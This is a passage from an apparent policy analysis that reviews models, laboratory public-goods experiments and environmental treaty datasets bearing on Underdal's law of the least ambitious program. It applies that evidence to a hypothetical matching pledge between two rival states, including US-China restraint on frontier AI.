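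Matching only among members looks most like an exchange of pledges between two rivals, but its failure here doesn't directly apply to that case. The test partly depends on whether outsiders want to join, and there are no outsiders in a world of two states.

The agreement among all twelve doesn't carry over to two states either. China's payoff was 49 percent lower than with no agreement, but it stayed because the other eleven would have responded to its exit in a way that left it even worse off. If one of only two states leaves, the matching ends and both return to having no agreement. A two-state pledge therefore has to make the laggard better off than it would be without one.

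### Models in which the smallest proposal binds everyone

Some economists have built something like Underdal's law into their models as a bargaining rule. Each country proposes a common percentage cut, and all of them adopt the smallest proposal. Finus justifies this rule on the grounds that an agreement needs consensus. Because these models assume the rule, they can show what follows from it but not that governments actually behave this way.

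The smallest-proposal rule gives countries no reason to exaggerate. Suppose that A would most like a common level of 3.5 and B one of 1.5, in each case half the country's own limit. The rule gives 1.5. B could get 1 by proposing 1, or 2 by proposing 2, but it likes both less than 1.5. A can't raise the result. If they instead split the difference between the proposals, honest proposals would give 2.5, but B could bring that down to 1.75 by proposing 0, and A could push it up to 4.25 by proposing 7. Finus argues that the smallest-proposal rule is less wasteful than it looks, because this kind of exaggeration can delay or prevent an agreement.

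The result, 1.5, is B's favourite level and only half of what B would accept. The rule therefore builds in the stronger version of the law, in which the laggard's own proposal prevails. Even so, Finus reports that when countries negotiate over equal percentage cuts, every country is better off than with no agreement and emissions fall, though by less than would be best for the world.

*Toward a Positive Theory of Coalition Formation and Endogenous Instrumental Choice* (Finus and Rundshagen, 1998) examines whether such an agreement would last, using a model where countries benefit equally from polluting but suffer differently from the damage. The countries interact repeatedly, make no side payments, and keep their promises only if the others would really punish cheating. According to Finus's summary, the paper compares five designs for a treaty that includes every country: an equal percentage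 cut or a common pollution tax, each set at either the smallest or the median proposal, and the tax that would be best for the world.

For global pollutants, neither the median proposals nor the ideal tax was stable. The smallest proposals were more likely to be stable, though still very unlikely, and percentage cuts were generally more stable than taxes. Agreements also achieved the least where cooperation would have been most valuable. This is another reason for modest treaties besides the laggard's veto, because an ambitious treaty might collapse even after the laggard had signed it. Altamirano-Cabrera, Finus and Dellink (2008), in *Do Abatement Quotas Lead to More Successful Climate Coalitions?*, were more hopeful about equal percentage cuts. In their analysis, agreements whose members set the cut by majority or unanimous vote overcame the incentive to free-ride within the group.

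Finus and Rundshagen also studied smaller groups, in which the most eager countries start an agreement and invite others one at a time. Each new member takes on part of the work but may lower the common target, so at some point the group does better if it stops growing. A small group of similar countries can achieve more than a treaty that includes everyone. Two rivals can't use this solution when the outcome depends on both of them.

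*Marching at the Pace of the Slowest* (Ward, Grundig and Zorick, 2001) follows a somewhat different logic from Underdal's, as Hovi and Sprinz note, although its title sounds like another version of the law. In its model of climate talks, leaders such as the European Union and the United States make proposals and try to influence veto players, who accept or reject the proposals. The model explains why policy had changed so little and why leaders who want less progress are in such a strong bargaining position. Reluctance therefore gives power to leaders as well as to states that only respond to proposals.

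The veto players in Ward, Grundig and Zorick's model include domestic lobbies as well as foreign governments. A matching pledge could also face domestic veto players. If B's president would accept 6 but its legislature only 3, and the pledge needs approval from both, B's limit is 3. To raise that limit, A would need to change minds in the legislature, since concessions to the president wouldn't raise it.

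### What the example leaves out

The example with A and B assumes that each state keeps its promise and can see what the other is doing. Finus shows that the gain from breaking a pollution agreement grows with the size of the cuts, so a pledge at 3 is more tempting to break than a pledge at 1. Matching lets A punish B for cheating by reducing its own restraint. But this also hurts A, and it hurts a laggard less than it would hurt a keen state, because the laggard cares less about what it loses. Finus concludes that if countries can punish cheating only by polluting more themselves, they can sustain only modest and fairly equal cuts, which counts particularly against the two-for-one offer.

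How likely each state is to detect the other's cheating, and how soon, also matters. If A can verify B's restraint only up to a level of 1, A may refuse to go beyond 1 itself, whatever B's limit is.

Real restraint also has more than one dimension. Suppose A would accept up to 7 on one measure and 2 on another, while B would accept 3 and 6. If they match each other on each measure separately, they reach at most 3 on the first and 2 on the second. If they negotiated both together, each might give way on the measure it minds less. Finus finds that most real examples of linking issues are bilateral, and that linking two issues can make cooperation easier to sustain, especially when the country that loses on one gains on the other. But this result assumes that a government values each issue independently, and linking may not help if success on one makes success on the other more valuable.

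A and B also do not bluff about their limits. Honesty may serve them best under the smallest-proposal rule, but if A is offering side payments, B has a reason to claim that its limit is 1 and ask for money to reach 3. A government can also appoint a negotiator who really is reluctant. Wangler and colleagues describe a two-country model by Segendorff in which each side appoints someone who cares less about the shared good than it does, because this weakens the other negotiator's position. In a related model by Buchholz, Haupt and Peters, voters elect governments that care less about the environment than they do, and the gap is wider when the countries sign an agreement. B's limit of 3 may therefore be its negotiator's limit, and lower than what the country itself would accept.

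Finally, the example keeps both limits fixed, but a rival's limit may depend on who is ahead. Suppose A accepts up to 7 only because it has a comfortable lead. If B catches up, A might accept no more than 2. The most that matching could yield would then fall from 3 to 2, and A would be the less ambitious state. B might refuse any equal restraint while it is behind, because equal restraint could preserve A's lead, but accept 3 once it caught up. The two governments might then never be willing to do 3 at the same time.

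## What laboratory experiments show about letting the lowest offer bind everyone

Economists have also tested the smallest-proposal rule in games played for money. Groups that used the rule mostly contributed more than groups whose members each decided alone, and the size of the difference depended on how many people took part and how unequal their interests were.

These experiments use a public-goods game, in which each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a shared project. A contribution benefits the whole group, but beyond some point it costs the player more than it returns to them. Each player, like the herring fleets, is therefore tempted to let others contribute instead.

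### Separate pledges, tailored deals and a common minimum

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested three ways of negotiating on 500 participants in Munich. Each group had four players. One started with 200 points and another with 120, and both got back 0.4 points for every point anyone in the group invested. A third started with 100 points and got back 0.8, and the fourth started with 80 and got back 0.6. Each point invested returned less than a point to the player who invested it, so a selfish player acting alone would invest nothing. The group did best with a total investment of 300 points.

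Players first chose whether to join the negotiations. Those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals on screen, then made their commitments. In some groups, each negotiator committed only themselves, much as governments do under the Paris climate agreement. In others, the negotiators tried to agree unanimously on a contribution for each of them, as governments had tried to do in the Kyoto talks. In the remaining groups, each negotiator proposed a single minimum for all of them, and the lowest proposal became binding. People who stayed out could invest whatever they liked, and anyone could invest more than they had promised.

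Schmidt and Ockenfels also varied whether players could break their promises, and ran a version in which all four players had identical interests. The table shows average investment as a percentage of what was best for the group. The averages include people who stayed out of the negotiations.

| Version | Separate pledges | Tailored deal | Lowest offer binds all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal players, promises enforced | 45 | 48 | 83 |
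| Unequal players, promises not enforced | 34 | 34 | 52 |
| Identical players, promises enforced | 41 | 58 | 57 |

When players were unequal and pledges were enforceable, the lowest-offer rule nearly doubled investment. Even without enforcement, groups using this rule invested more than groups using either of the other two kinds of pledge with enforcement.

Tailored deals did badly mainly because only 43 percent of the negotiations produced one. When negotiators agreed, they committed to 87 percent of the ideal level on average, close to the 89 percent under the lowest-offer rule. When the players were identical, equal shares were an obvious solution, and the lowest-offer rule lost its advantage over tailored deals. So part of the rule's advantage is its simplicity, which might matter less to two governments with months to negotiate than to four strangers who have three minutes.

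The lowest-offer rule kept its advantage over separate pledges in every version. This comparison is the most relevant to matching. Under both arrangements, nobody has to do more than they offered, but under the lowest-offer rule an offer also affects what the others do.

### Why people offered more

Suppose the lowest proposal is 40 points, and it comes from a player who gets back 0.4 of a point for each point anyone invests. If that player raises it to 41, all four players invest one more point. The player gives up 1 point and gets back 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, a gain of 0.6. With separate pledges, the player would give up the same 1 point and get back only 0.4.

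A selfish player does best to propose the minimum they would most like everyone to adopt, as in the models that assume this rule. The Munich results suggest people respond to this incentive. When all four players joined the negotiations, their commitments averaged 96 percent of the ideal level.

But no player in these groups wanted to do much less than the others. The two players with the lowest returns wanted everyone to invest 85 points, and the other two wanted 75. Investing 75 each was also best for the group, so a selfish player had no reason to propose less than the ideal amount. The experiment therefore can't show how well the rule works when one party wants very little. It does support the matching model's prediction that parties will do much more than they would alone.

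The number of parties also matters. With only two negotiators, a player with a return of 0.4 gets back 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 points when the common minimum rises by one point, which is less than the point it invests. Schmidt and Ockenfels's theory therefore predicts a minimum of zero for any pair that includes such a player, although the other two players, with returns of 0.8 and 0.6, would gain from investing as much as they could. In a game like this, two parties will raise their offers only if each gets back more than half a point for every point invested by either. A result from a group of four or ten doesn't show whether two rival governments would meet the equivalent condition.

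### Larger groups and the choice to stay out

*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) reports an experiment with 500 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten that stayed together for ten rounds. All the players had the same interests. Each point contributed gave every member of the group 10 units of the game's currency, and contributing *q* points cost the contributor *q*² units. A selfish player would contribute 5 points, while the group would do best if everyone contributed 50.

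Players contributed an average of 12.3 points when they chose their own contributions and 22.1 when the lowest proposal bound all ten players. The gap widened with practice. In the last five rounds, contributions averaged 8.9 points without the rule and 27.5 with it, and groups using the rule achieved 58 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 12 percent for groups without it.

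Groups varied widely around these averages. Some rose to the ideal level, but others stayed low because one or more members kept proposing little, as one would expect from Underdal's law. There were only ten groups under each rule, and when Dannenberg and colleagues compared whole groups, the overall difference in contributions was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The direction of the effect is credible, but the estimate of its exact size is not reliable.

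In other versions, players could choose whether to join a coalition. When members had to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole, an average of 3.5 people joined. Halving that requirement should in theory have attracted six members instead of three, but only 3.2 joined, and average contributions fell from 12.1 to 8.5. When members could instead propose a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding, 5.1 people joined and contributions across the whole group averaged 14.8.

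People seemed more willing to join when they had some control over what joining would cost. However, larger coalitions tended to set minimums further below what would have been best for their members, and strict minimums in one round made people less likely to join in the next. The published version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), concludes that voluntary coalitions therefore achieve less than a rule that includes everyone.

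The ability to go ahead with only willing members helps explain some of the success of coalitions elsewhere, but two rivals don't have that option. In *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods* (Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay, 2025), contributions rose partly because the more public-spirited players joined the coalition and the others stayed out. Coalition members decided by majority vote, so the experiment did not test the lowest-offer rule.

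### "I will if you will"

In a 2015 *Nature* article, "Price carbon – I will if you will", the physicist David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft proposed using this kind of reciprocity in climate negotiations. Countries would negotiate a common price for carbon emissions instead of a separate emissions target for each country. A government would commit to the price on condition that others did the same.

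Schmidt and Ockenfels argue that a price makes agreement easier because it gives negotiators one number that applies to every country in the same way. A government can also support a high price without fear that others will leave it to bear the cost alone. Governments could reach the price through taxes, tradable permits or a mixture, and it would be fairly easy for others to measure and compare. A uniform price also reduces emissions at the lowest total cost. Ockenfels co-wrote both the proposal and the Munich study, so the experiment partly tested his own idea, though he and Schmidt registered its design in advance.

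Even so, Schmidt and Ockenfels don't recommend applying the lowest-offer rule to all 192 countries they count. They argue that some governments will always be unwilling, so matching the least willing would prevent any cooperation. They would start with a club of major economies such as the United States, Europe, China and Japan, then draw in others with border taxes and financial help. They largely concede Underdal's point by proposing to start without parties that are too reluctant.

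### Unequal players

A uniform commitment may also work badly for unequal parties. The same carbon price could cost a country that depends on coal much more than one that doesn't, and the lowest offer is likely to come from the party that gains least.

Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2014), in *The impact of burden sharing rules*, tested this with 336 students in Magdeburg. Each player in a group of four started with 20 tokens. For every token anyone contributed, two of the players got back 0.7 and the other two got back 0.3. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and the table gives averages for the last five.

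| Rule | Contribution, low-return players | Contribution, high-return players | Earnings, low-return players | Earnings, high-return players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides alone | 2.0 | 5.8 | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| Equal minimum for all | 5.7 | 7.0 | 21.9 | 30.9 |
| Separate minimum for each type | 3.7 | 9.9 | 24.5 | 29.1 |
| Burdens set to equalise earnings | 3.4 | 16.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

Raising the equal minimum by one token returned 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 tokens even to a low-return player, so every selfish player should have proposed the full 20. Players proposed about half that on average, and because the lowest proposal bound everyone, the minimum averaged only 4.2 tokens over the ten rounds. A single player usually set it, most often one with a low return. Low-return players earned slightly less than when everyone decided alone, and high-return players received nearly all the benefit.

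Kesternich and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low offers. Low-return players may have disliked falling behind high-return players. If everyone had contributed 20 tokens, low-return players would have gained 4 each and high-return players 36. Low-return players may also have expected high-return players to contribute more than the minimum anyway, which those players did.

Under the rule designed to equalise earnings, each player proposed a total contribution for the whole group, and the lowest proposal still bound everyone. Each high-return player had to supply 45 percent of the lowest total and each low-return player 5 percent, until the high-return players ran out of tokens. Contributions averaged 9.9, compared with 6.4 under the equal minimum. Low-return players earned much more than under any other rule. High-return players earned about as much as under the equal minimum, though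 they earned slightly more (32.1) when players proposed a group total and split it equally.

The low-return players kept their veto and still usually made the lowest proposal, but they had less reason to make it low. The most restraint a laggard would accept on equal terms may therefore be a poor guide to what it would accept if the other side did more. Treaties with unequal duties are based on this idea.

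The rule that set a separate minimum for each type is the closest these experiments come to a pledge between two parties. The two high-return players proposed a minimum that bound only themselves. Each extra token they both contributed returned 1.4 to each of them, so both would have gained by raising the minimum to 20. By the last round, only 3 of the 18 pairs had a minimum of 18 or more, and 7 had a minimum of zero. Kesternich and colleagues could only speculate that the other two players may have discouraged the pair by offering little while benefiting from whatever the pair contributed.

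Schmidt and Ockenfels's players in Munich were also unequal, yet most of them proposed high minimums. One likely reason is that even those who gained least from a common minimum gained 0.6 of a point for each point they invested under it, three times as much as the low-return players in Magdeburg. The Munich players also had three minutes to respond to one another's proposals, while the Magdeburg players made theirs simultaneously. How much each difference contributed is unclear.

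Unequal wealth can also cause problems. Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2017), in *On the performance of rule-based contribution schemes under endowment heterogeneity*, gave players different amounts of money to start with. Rules based on the lowest offer brought only limited gains over voluntary giving when these amounts were assigned at random, but substantial gains when players had earned them through effort, mostly because voluntary giving was lower in that case. People's idea of a fair burden appeared to depend on how the differences had arisen. American and Chinese negotiators might similarly disagree about a fair burden if the Americans see their technological lead as earned and the Chinese see it as protected by export controls.

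If equal shares don't work, the parties have to agree on some other division. In *Voting for burden sharing rules in public goods games*, Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm (2017) let groups of three people with unequal wealth vote on a rule before making proposals. The options were equal contributions, contributions in proportion to wealth, and contributions that would equalise earnings. Most groups agreed on a rule and cooperated more as a result. In groups that failed to agree, cooperation fell below the level in groups that had never had a choice. On average, people who could vote still earned more than people who had to rely on voluntary giving.

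### From students to rival governments

Participants in these experiments were mostly students or in their twenties, and they played for small sums, around €20 each in Munich and €11 in Magdeburg. They spoke only for themselves, with no legislature or industry to satisfy. They also knew exactly what was at stake, and in Munich the screen showed how much each proposal would pay every player. Two governments negotiating over AI would have to guess how much they would lose by accepting a given limit, how much it would improve safety and what the other side stood to gain.

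Most of the experiments enforced the minimum automatically. When Schmidt and Ockenfels left it unenforced, people using the lowest-offer rule promised 78 percent of the ideal level and invested 52 percent, while those making separate pledges promised 65 percent and invested 34 percent. The Munich players met new partners each round, so they couldn't punish someone who had cheated them, whereas two governments might be able to punish each other. But a government might also gain far more by breaking its word on AI than a student could by breaking a promise in the experiment.

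The biggest difference is probably rivalry. The experimenters paid each player for their own points, and nobody became richer or safer because another player did worse. Even a mild dislike of a rival's gains could have changed the results. Under the equal minimum in Magdeburg, raising everyone's contribution by one token gained a low-return player 0.2 tokens and a high-return player 1.8. If the low-return player had counted each token gained by one of the high-return players as a loss of an eighth of a token, the low-return player's best proposal would have been zero.

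Rivalry does less harm when both sides gain equally from a higher minimum, because a player would then still want one unless they disliked the rival's gains as much as they valued their own. Burdens that equalise the gains therefore look attractive for a deal between rivals. Kesternich and colleagues could calculate those burdens because they had set the payoffs themselves, but Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on how much each would gain. Each would have a reason to understate its own gain.

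## What treaty datasets show

Researchers who study treaties have to infer from the historical record what each government stood to gain, whereas experimenters can set the payoffs in their games. They need to compare the agreement with the limit set by the least ambitious government and also estimate what each government would have done without the agreement.

Four invented fishing treaties show why they need all of this. Each sets a common cut in the catch, and the figures are percentages.

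| Treaty | Laggard's cut with no treaty | Laggard's limit | Agreed cut | Extra cut by the laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Fits the law |
| X | 0 | 40 | 35 | 35 | Fits the law |
| Y | 10 | 25 | 10 | 0 | Fits the law, but something else kept the cut small |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | Breaks the law, unless the laggard got something in return |

The extra cut measures an agreement's *depth*, which is how much more it makes states do than they would have done without it. Treaty Y has no depth, but the laggard's reluctance isn't the reason, because the laggard would have accepted a much larger cut. Treaty X is deep and still within the laggard's limit. Depth alone therefore can't show whether the law holds. The laggard's limit is also needed, and it is the hardest of these numbers to observe.

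The large studies each supply only part of the evidence needed to test the law. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) analyses experts' judgements of how much agreements changed behaviour and whether keen or reluctant states held more power, but not how far the reluctant states would have gone. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues) records what 211 global environmental treaties contain and how many countries ratified them, but has no measure of what governments wanted or would have done alone. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) covers what governments would have done anyway, but only in a few cases.

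### How often decisions need everyone's consent

Underdal assumed that an international rule normally needs the consent of every state it covers. The best evidence on this comes from a database of 23 environmental regimes coded by 46 specialists, according to the University of Giessen's *International Regimes Database*. A regime is the set of rules and procedures states use to manage an issue such as whaling, and may include several treaties. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce the results.

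| Decision rule | Share of formal rules (%) | Share of rules used in practice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 27 | 21 |
| Consensus | 20 | 58 |
| Qualified majority | 22 | 8 |
| Simple majority | 3 | 1 |
| Other weighted or unweighted voting | 3 | 0 |
| Right to opt out or object | 10 | 7 |
| No decision rule | 14 | 3 |
| Number of codings | 1,634 | 1,291 |

Unanimity and consensus together make up 47 percent of the formal rules and 79 percent of those used in practice. These are shares of the decision rules that specialists recorded, so they do not show that 79 percent of treaties give every member a veto. Following the *International Regimes Database (IRD) Data Protocol* (Breitmeier, Levy and colleagues, 1996), the specialists divided each regime into elements, such as a main convention and its protocols, and treated the periods before and after a major change separately. For each element,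 they listed the types of decision it provided for, such as revising rules, admitting members or settling disputes, and marked the decision rules that applied to each type.

The percentages are shares of these marks, so a regime with many types of decision counts for more than one with few, and a vote on admitting a member counts as much as a vote on cutting pollution. Two experts independently coded most elements, so the table may count some rules twice. The right to object was another option on the same list, so the 10 and 7 percent figures don't show how often states combine it with majority voting.

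Even so, the gap between rules and practice is large. Qualified majorities account for 22 percent of the formal rules but 8 percent of practice, while the share for consensus is nearly three times as high in practice. Governments seem to look for consensus even when the rules would let them outvote someone, much as EU governments do.

This supports Underdal's assumption about consent, though not the conclusion drawn from it. Only two of the 23 regimes are bilateral, but that matters little here because a deal between two states always needs the consent of both.

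### Voting rules and power

If vetoes by laggards hold regimes back, regimes that use majority voting should achieve more. Breitmeier and colleagues, including Underdal, tested this using 172 coded elements from the International Regimes Database and data from the Oslo-Seattle Project, which covered 14 regimes and had 37 usable cases.

Majority voting was only weakly associated with good results in both datasets. After controlling for one other factor at a time, the association in the International Regimes Database averaged 0.17 for compliance and 0.10 for improvement in the underlying problem, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the Oslo-Seattle data, it averaged 0.01 for changes in behaviour and 0.08 for solving the problem. With several factors controlled for together, majority voting was associated with higher compliance in all five models for the larger database, but the estimate was significant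 at the 10 percent level in only one. For improvement in the problem, four of six estimates were negative.

Majority voting may matter so little because it helps only when the states that want more action are also powerful. In an earlier analysis of the Oslo-Seattle cases, Underdal found that moving from consensus to qualified majorities improved results mainly, and perhaps only, under that condition. Breitmeier and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in the larger database. They conclude that a demanding voting rule and a powerful laggard can each keep a regime weak, and that once one is present, the other adds little. The United States and China are so powerful that outvoting either would probably change little.

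The figures on power are less reliable than those on voting rules. Experts judged that keen states had the advantage in 70 percent of cases in the International Regimes Database but only 42 percent in the Oslo-Seattle data. Some of this gap arises because the two teams chose different sets of regimes, but they also disagreed about regimes that both had coded.

The results also differed by type of problem. In the International Regimes Database, the correlation between the power of keen states and a regime's contribution to compliance was 0.53 where interests conflicted most and −0.14 where they largely agreed. But measuring conflict by the incentive to cheat reversed the pattern, so these correlations are only weak evidence that power matters most between rivals.

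Regimes that decide by consensus can still succeed. In cases where a problem had improved considerably under consensus rules, experts credited the regime with a very strong causal role 26 percent of the time and a significant one 44 percent of the time. This is compatible with the law, because the most a laggard will accept in an agreement can be well above what it would do alone.

Starting conditions also matter a great deal. In the Oslo-Seattle data, the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 when institutions and leadership were strong, the problem was well understood, and there was little conflict of interest. The odds were 1 to 8 when institutions and leadership were weak, the problem was poorly understood, and interests conflicted sharply. Talks between Washington and Beijing on frontier AI would probably start closer to the second situation, although no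 one can estimate their odds of success from 37 environmental cases.

### Opening positions and outcomes

A more direct test compares what governments asked for with what they got. If the least ambitious government's proposal prevails, outcomes should lie close to its opening position. They should lie nearer the middle if governments compromise evenly, and nearer the strongest state's position if that state prevails.

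Numbers are available for the negotiations over the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The United States first proposed a 95 percent cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals depleting the ozone layer, while other states suggested only a freeze. Benveniste and colleagues, citing Edward Parson's history of the talks, describe the agreed cut of 50 percent as a pragmatic midpoint. If a freeze counts as a cut of zero, the exact midpoint was 47.5 percent.

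This counts against the stronger version of the law, in which the laggard's own proposal is adopted. The weaker version could still hold, because an opening position is a bargaining move and the states that asked for a freeze may have been willing all along to accept a 50 percent cut. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and eased the transition for developing countries, so governments were not judging the cut only "on its own merits".

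Power seems to have mattered more in the 1978 agreement on pollution from oil tankers. President Carter had proposed strict equipment standards and threatened to impose them on every tanker entering an American port. Benveniste and colleagues describe the result as a compromise between the United States and countries that represented shipbuilders and independent tanker owners.

In both cases the United States asked for more restraint, so its power worked against the laggards. A superpower that wanted less could use the same power to keep an agreement weak. Two famous treaties also can't show where outcomes usually fall, because Benveniste and colleagues picked their cases to study the effect of ambitious goals, and talks that collapsed would not have produced a treaty to examine.

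### Why a shallow treaty proves little

The best-known argument about treaty depth starts from the fact that most governments keep most of their treaty promises, even when nobody would punish them for breaking them. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that this might be because the promises were easy to keep. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues summarise the reasoning in the working paper *Is There a ‘Depth versus Participation’ Dilemma in International Cooperation?* Deep cooperation produces results that differ substantially from what states would do on their own, so it gives them more reason to cheat and usually needs strong enforcement. High compliance without enforcement therefore suggests that a treaty requires little of its members.

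One of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's examples seems to fit Underdal's law well. Mediterranean governments reached consensus on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. But the example doesn't show which governments refused stricter rules or how much restriction they would have accepted.

The 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions is a better-documented case of a treaty that may have changed little, even though its members met their target. They had promised to cut emissions by at least 30 percent from their 1980 level. European emissions of the gases that cause acid rain fell by 45 percent between 1980 and 1994.

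By 1983, however, before anyone had negotiated a protocol, most West European governments had committed to large cuts in sulphur emissions. France had worked out that its nuclear power programme would reduce its emissions anyway. Benveniste and colleagues report that scholars broadly agree the cuts came mainly from what individual governments already wanted. They quote the economist Scott Barrett's view that the treaty "merely codified what states were planning to do anyway".

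The protocol was probably shallow, but the most reluctant governments did not set its terms. Britain, Poland and the United States had refused to sign it. It was shallow because most of the countries that joined already intended to make the cuts. A researcher who took its shallowness as proof of Underdal's law would get this case wrong.

The Montreal Protocol was probably deeper. The United States had banned CFC aerosols in 1978, and several other countries had banned them or cut back voluntarily, but these measures didn't cover industrial uses such as electronics. When the protocol was signed in 1987, nobody knew what it would cost to halve CFC use in countries that had already given up aerosols, so the commitment went beyond existing plans.

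The temptation to cheat and the next election can also keep a treaty shallow, as in the models discussed earlier, even if no laggard vetoes a deeper one.

The International Regimes Database offers some evidence against the claim that compliance mostly reflects easy promises. In 52 of the 80 instances where states met or exceeded a regime's requirements, experts judged that the regime had a large effect on their behaviour. Regimes whose rules the experts rated as deep or dense also tended to have higher compliance and more improvement in the problem, with average correlations of 0.40 and 0.33 after controlling for other factors (Breitmeier and colleagues).

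Two other results fit Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's suspicion better. High compliance was associated with smaller contributions to solving the problem, and so were legally binding rules. One possible reason is that governments agree to be bound only when the rules demand less of them, though Breitmeier and colleagues found only weak support for this. The experts' ratings are also a limited measure of depth in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense. A rule may look demanding even if the states that adopted it were already following it, and people who specialise in a regime may overestimate its influence.

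### Depth and participation

Many scholars believe that treaties face a trade-off between depth and participation, in which the more a treaty demands, the fewer countries join. This resembles Underdal's law, except that under the law a reluctant state can block the agreement or weaken it for everyone, whereas in the trade-off it can simply stay out.

Bernauer and colleagues tested for this trade-off with the 211 treaties, all open to every country. They counted how many countries had ratified each treaty by 2006, a number that ranged from 1 to 180. They estimated how this number varied with particular features of the text, allowing for how long the treaty had been open.

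| Feature of the treaty | Change in number of ratifications (%) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30 | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6 | No |
| Enforcement | +6 | No |
| Assistance open to all members | +79 | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648 | Yes |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29 | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34 | Yes |

Specific targets seemed to deter countries from ratifying, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Assistance for developing countries raised ratification by more than specific targets lowered it. If we multiply the two estimates, a treaty with both features would attract about five times as many ratifications as a similar treaty with neither.

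The 648 percent figure almost certainly overstates the effect of assistance itself. Negotiators are more likely to include aid when a treaty needs both rich and poor countries to join, and such treaties would attract many members anyway. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they could not fully correct for it. The effect of targets is also uncertain. It was small and statistically insignificant in their earlier working paper, which used a similar set of treaties. The researchers could record only whether a treaty had an enforcement provision, not how strong it was, so they may have found no effect of enforcement because most of these provisions are too weak to discourage countries from joining.

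The biggest problem with using treaty datasets to test Underdal's law is that they cover only what happens after a treaty exists. Before then, negotiators may have removed whatever a reluctant government would not accept, or abandoned the talks. Bernauer and colleagues admit that lowest-common-denominator bargaining could have led them to underestimate how much specific targets deter countries from joining. They knew of no large statistical study that covered both the negotiation and ratification of treaties.

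Ratifications vary widely from treaty to treaty in these datasets, which is a weak reason to doubt that the law of the least ambitious program is a serious problem. If negotiators had trimmed every treaty to suit nearly every government, nearly every government should have ratified each one. But a treaty may suit every government at the negotiating table and not interest a hundred others, and a legislature may reject what its own government accepted. Ratifications could therefore vary widely even if every treaty had gone only as far as the least ambitious government in the negotiations would accept.

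The estimated effect of unanimous voting in a treaty's main decision-making body on ratifications was slightly negative and not statistically significant. A government should find it safer to join a treaty if it can veto later decisions, but countries did not seem to value a future veto enough to produce a detectable increase in ratifications in this data.

Little of this carries over to a pledge between two rivals, which is useless unless both take part. Aid to poor countries is also a doubtful guide to what would persuade the United States or China. A theoretical result that Bernauer and colleagues cite is more relevant. In a 2004 model by the political scientist Michael Gilligan, the trade-off between depth and participation arises only when all members have to adopt the same level of policy, as they would under a matching pledge.

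### Treaties that grow

Underdal's law describes what states can agree on at a given moment. A treaty that starts with only what the least ambitious state will accept might become stricter if that state later accepts more. The Montreal Protocol changed 19 times between 1990 and 2018, covering more and more chemicals, and gained 151 new members after it came into force. The 1973 agreement on polar bears, by contrast, has never changed.

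*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* uses 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 to examine such differences, and suggests trade restrictions as an explanation. Companies that profit from a restriction, such as makers of a substitute for a banned chemical, may lobby for stricter rules. Companies in countries outside the treaty may press their governments to join if they lose access to a market. Some businesses that first opposed the Montreal Protocol later developed substitutes, and by the early 1990s they wanted it strengthened.

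The statistics fit this account. Each additional type of trade restriction was associated with about 23 percent more amendments and 15 percent more countries joining later, after controlling for the treaty's age and length. Provisions that made trade easier had no clear effect. Restrictions were associated with more amendments only in treaties that had a formal procedure for adopting them.

But a treaty with many amendments hasn't necessarily become deeper. In a random sample of 183 amendments, 60 percent clearly improved environmental protection or the institutions behind it, another 30 percent probably did, and only 2 percent appeared to weaken protection. A stronger institution may still leave emissions unchanged, though, and the study doesn't estimate what governments would have done without the amendments. It controls for a treaty's initial depth using the text's word count, which is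 a crude measure. Governments that wanted strong treaties may simply have included both trade restrictions and plans to expand them.

If the explanation is right, how far the least ambitious party will go depends partly on the treaty itself, since a modest first agreement can create businesses that want a stricter second one. Something similar could happen with AI if compulsory testing created companies that profited from it.

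Slow revision would also be a problem for an AI treaty, because a fixed cap could quickly lose its force. Even the Montreal Protocol, which is unusually adaptable, changed only about once every 18 months on average.

### Ambitious goals without obligations

Governments sometimes accept a very ambitious goal on condition that it isn't binding, as they did in the 2015 Paris Agreement with the aim of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. If such goals later led reluctant governments to do more, states could get past the limit set by the least ambitious government by agreeing on a nonbinding goal first.

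Benveniste and colleagues searched 696 international environmental agreements for specific, ambitious goals that were not legally binding. They found 93 agreements that relied on such goals alone. After they set aside small local problems, eight issues remained, including acid rain, marine fisheries and desertification. For each issue, they looked for costly policy changes after governments adopted the goal, then examined whether the goal could have caused them.

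On five of the eight issues, including climate change before the Paris Agreement, they found no real sign that the goal had led to costly changes in policy. Policy on oil pollution from ships did change, but accidents, new techniques and American pressure explained this better than the goal did. On the last two issues, acid rain and the ozone layer, the goals might have had some effect, mostly by encouraging governments that were already keen to act.

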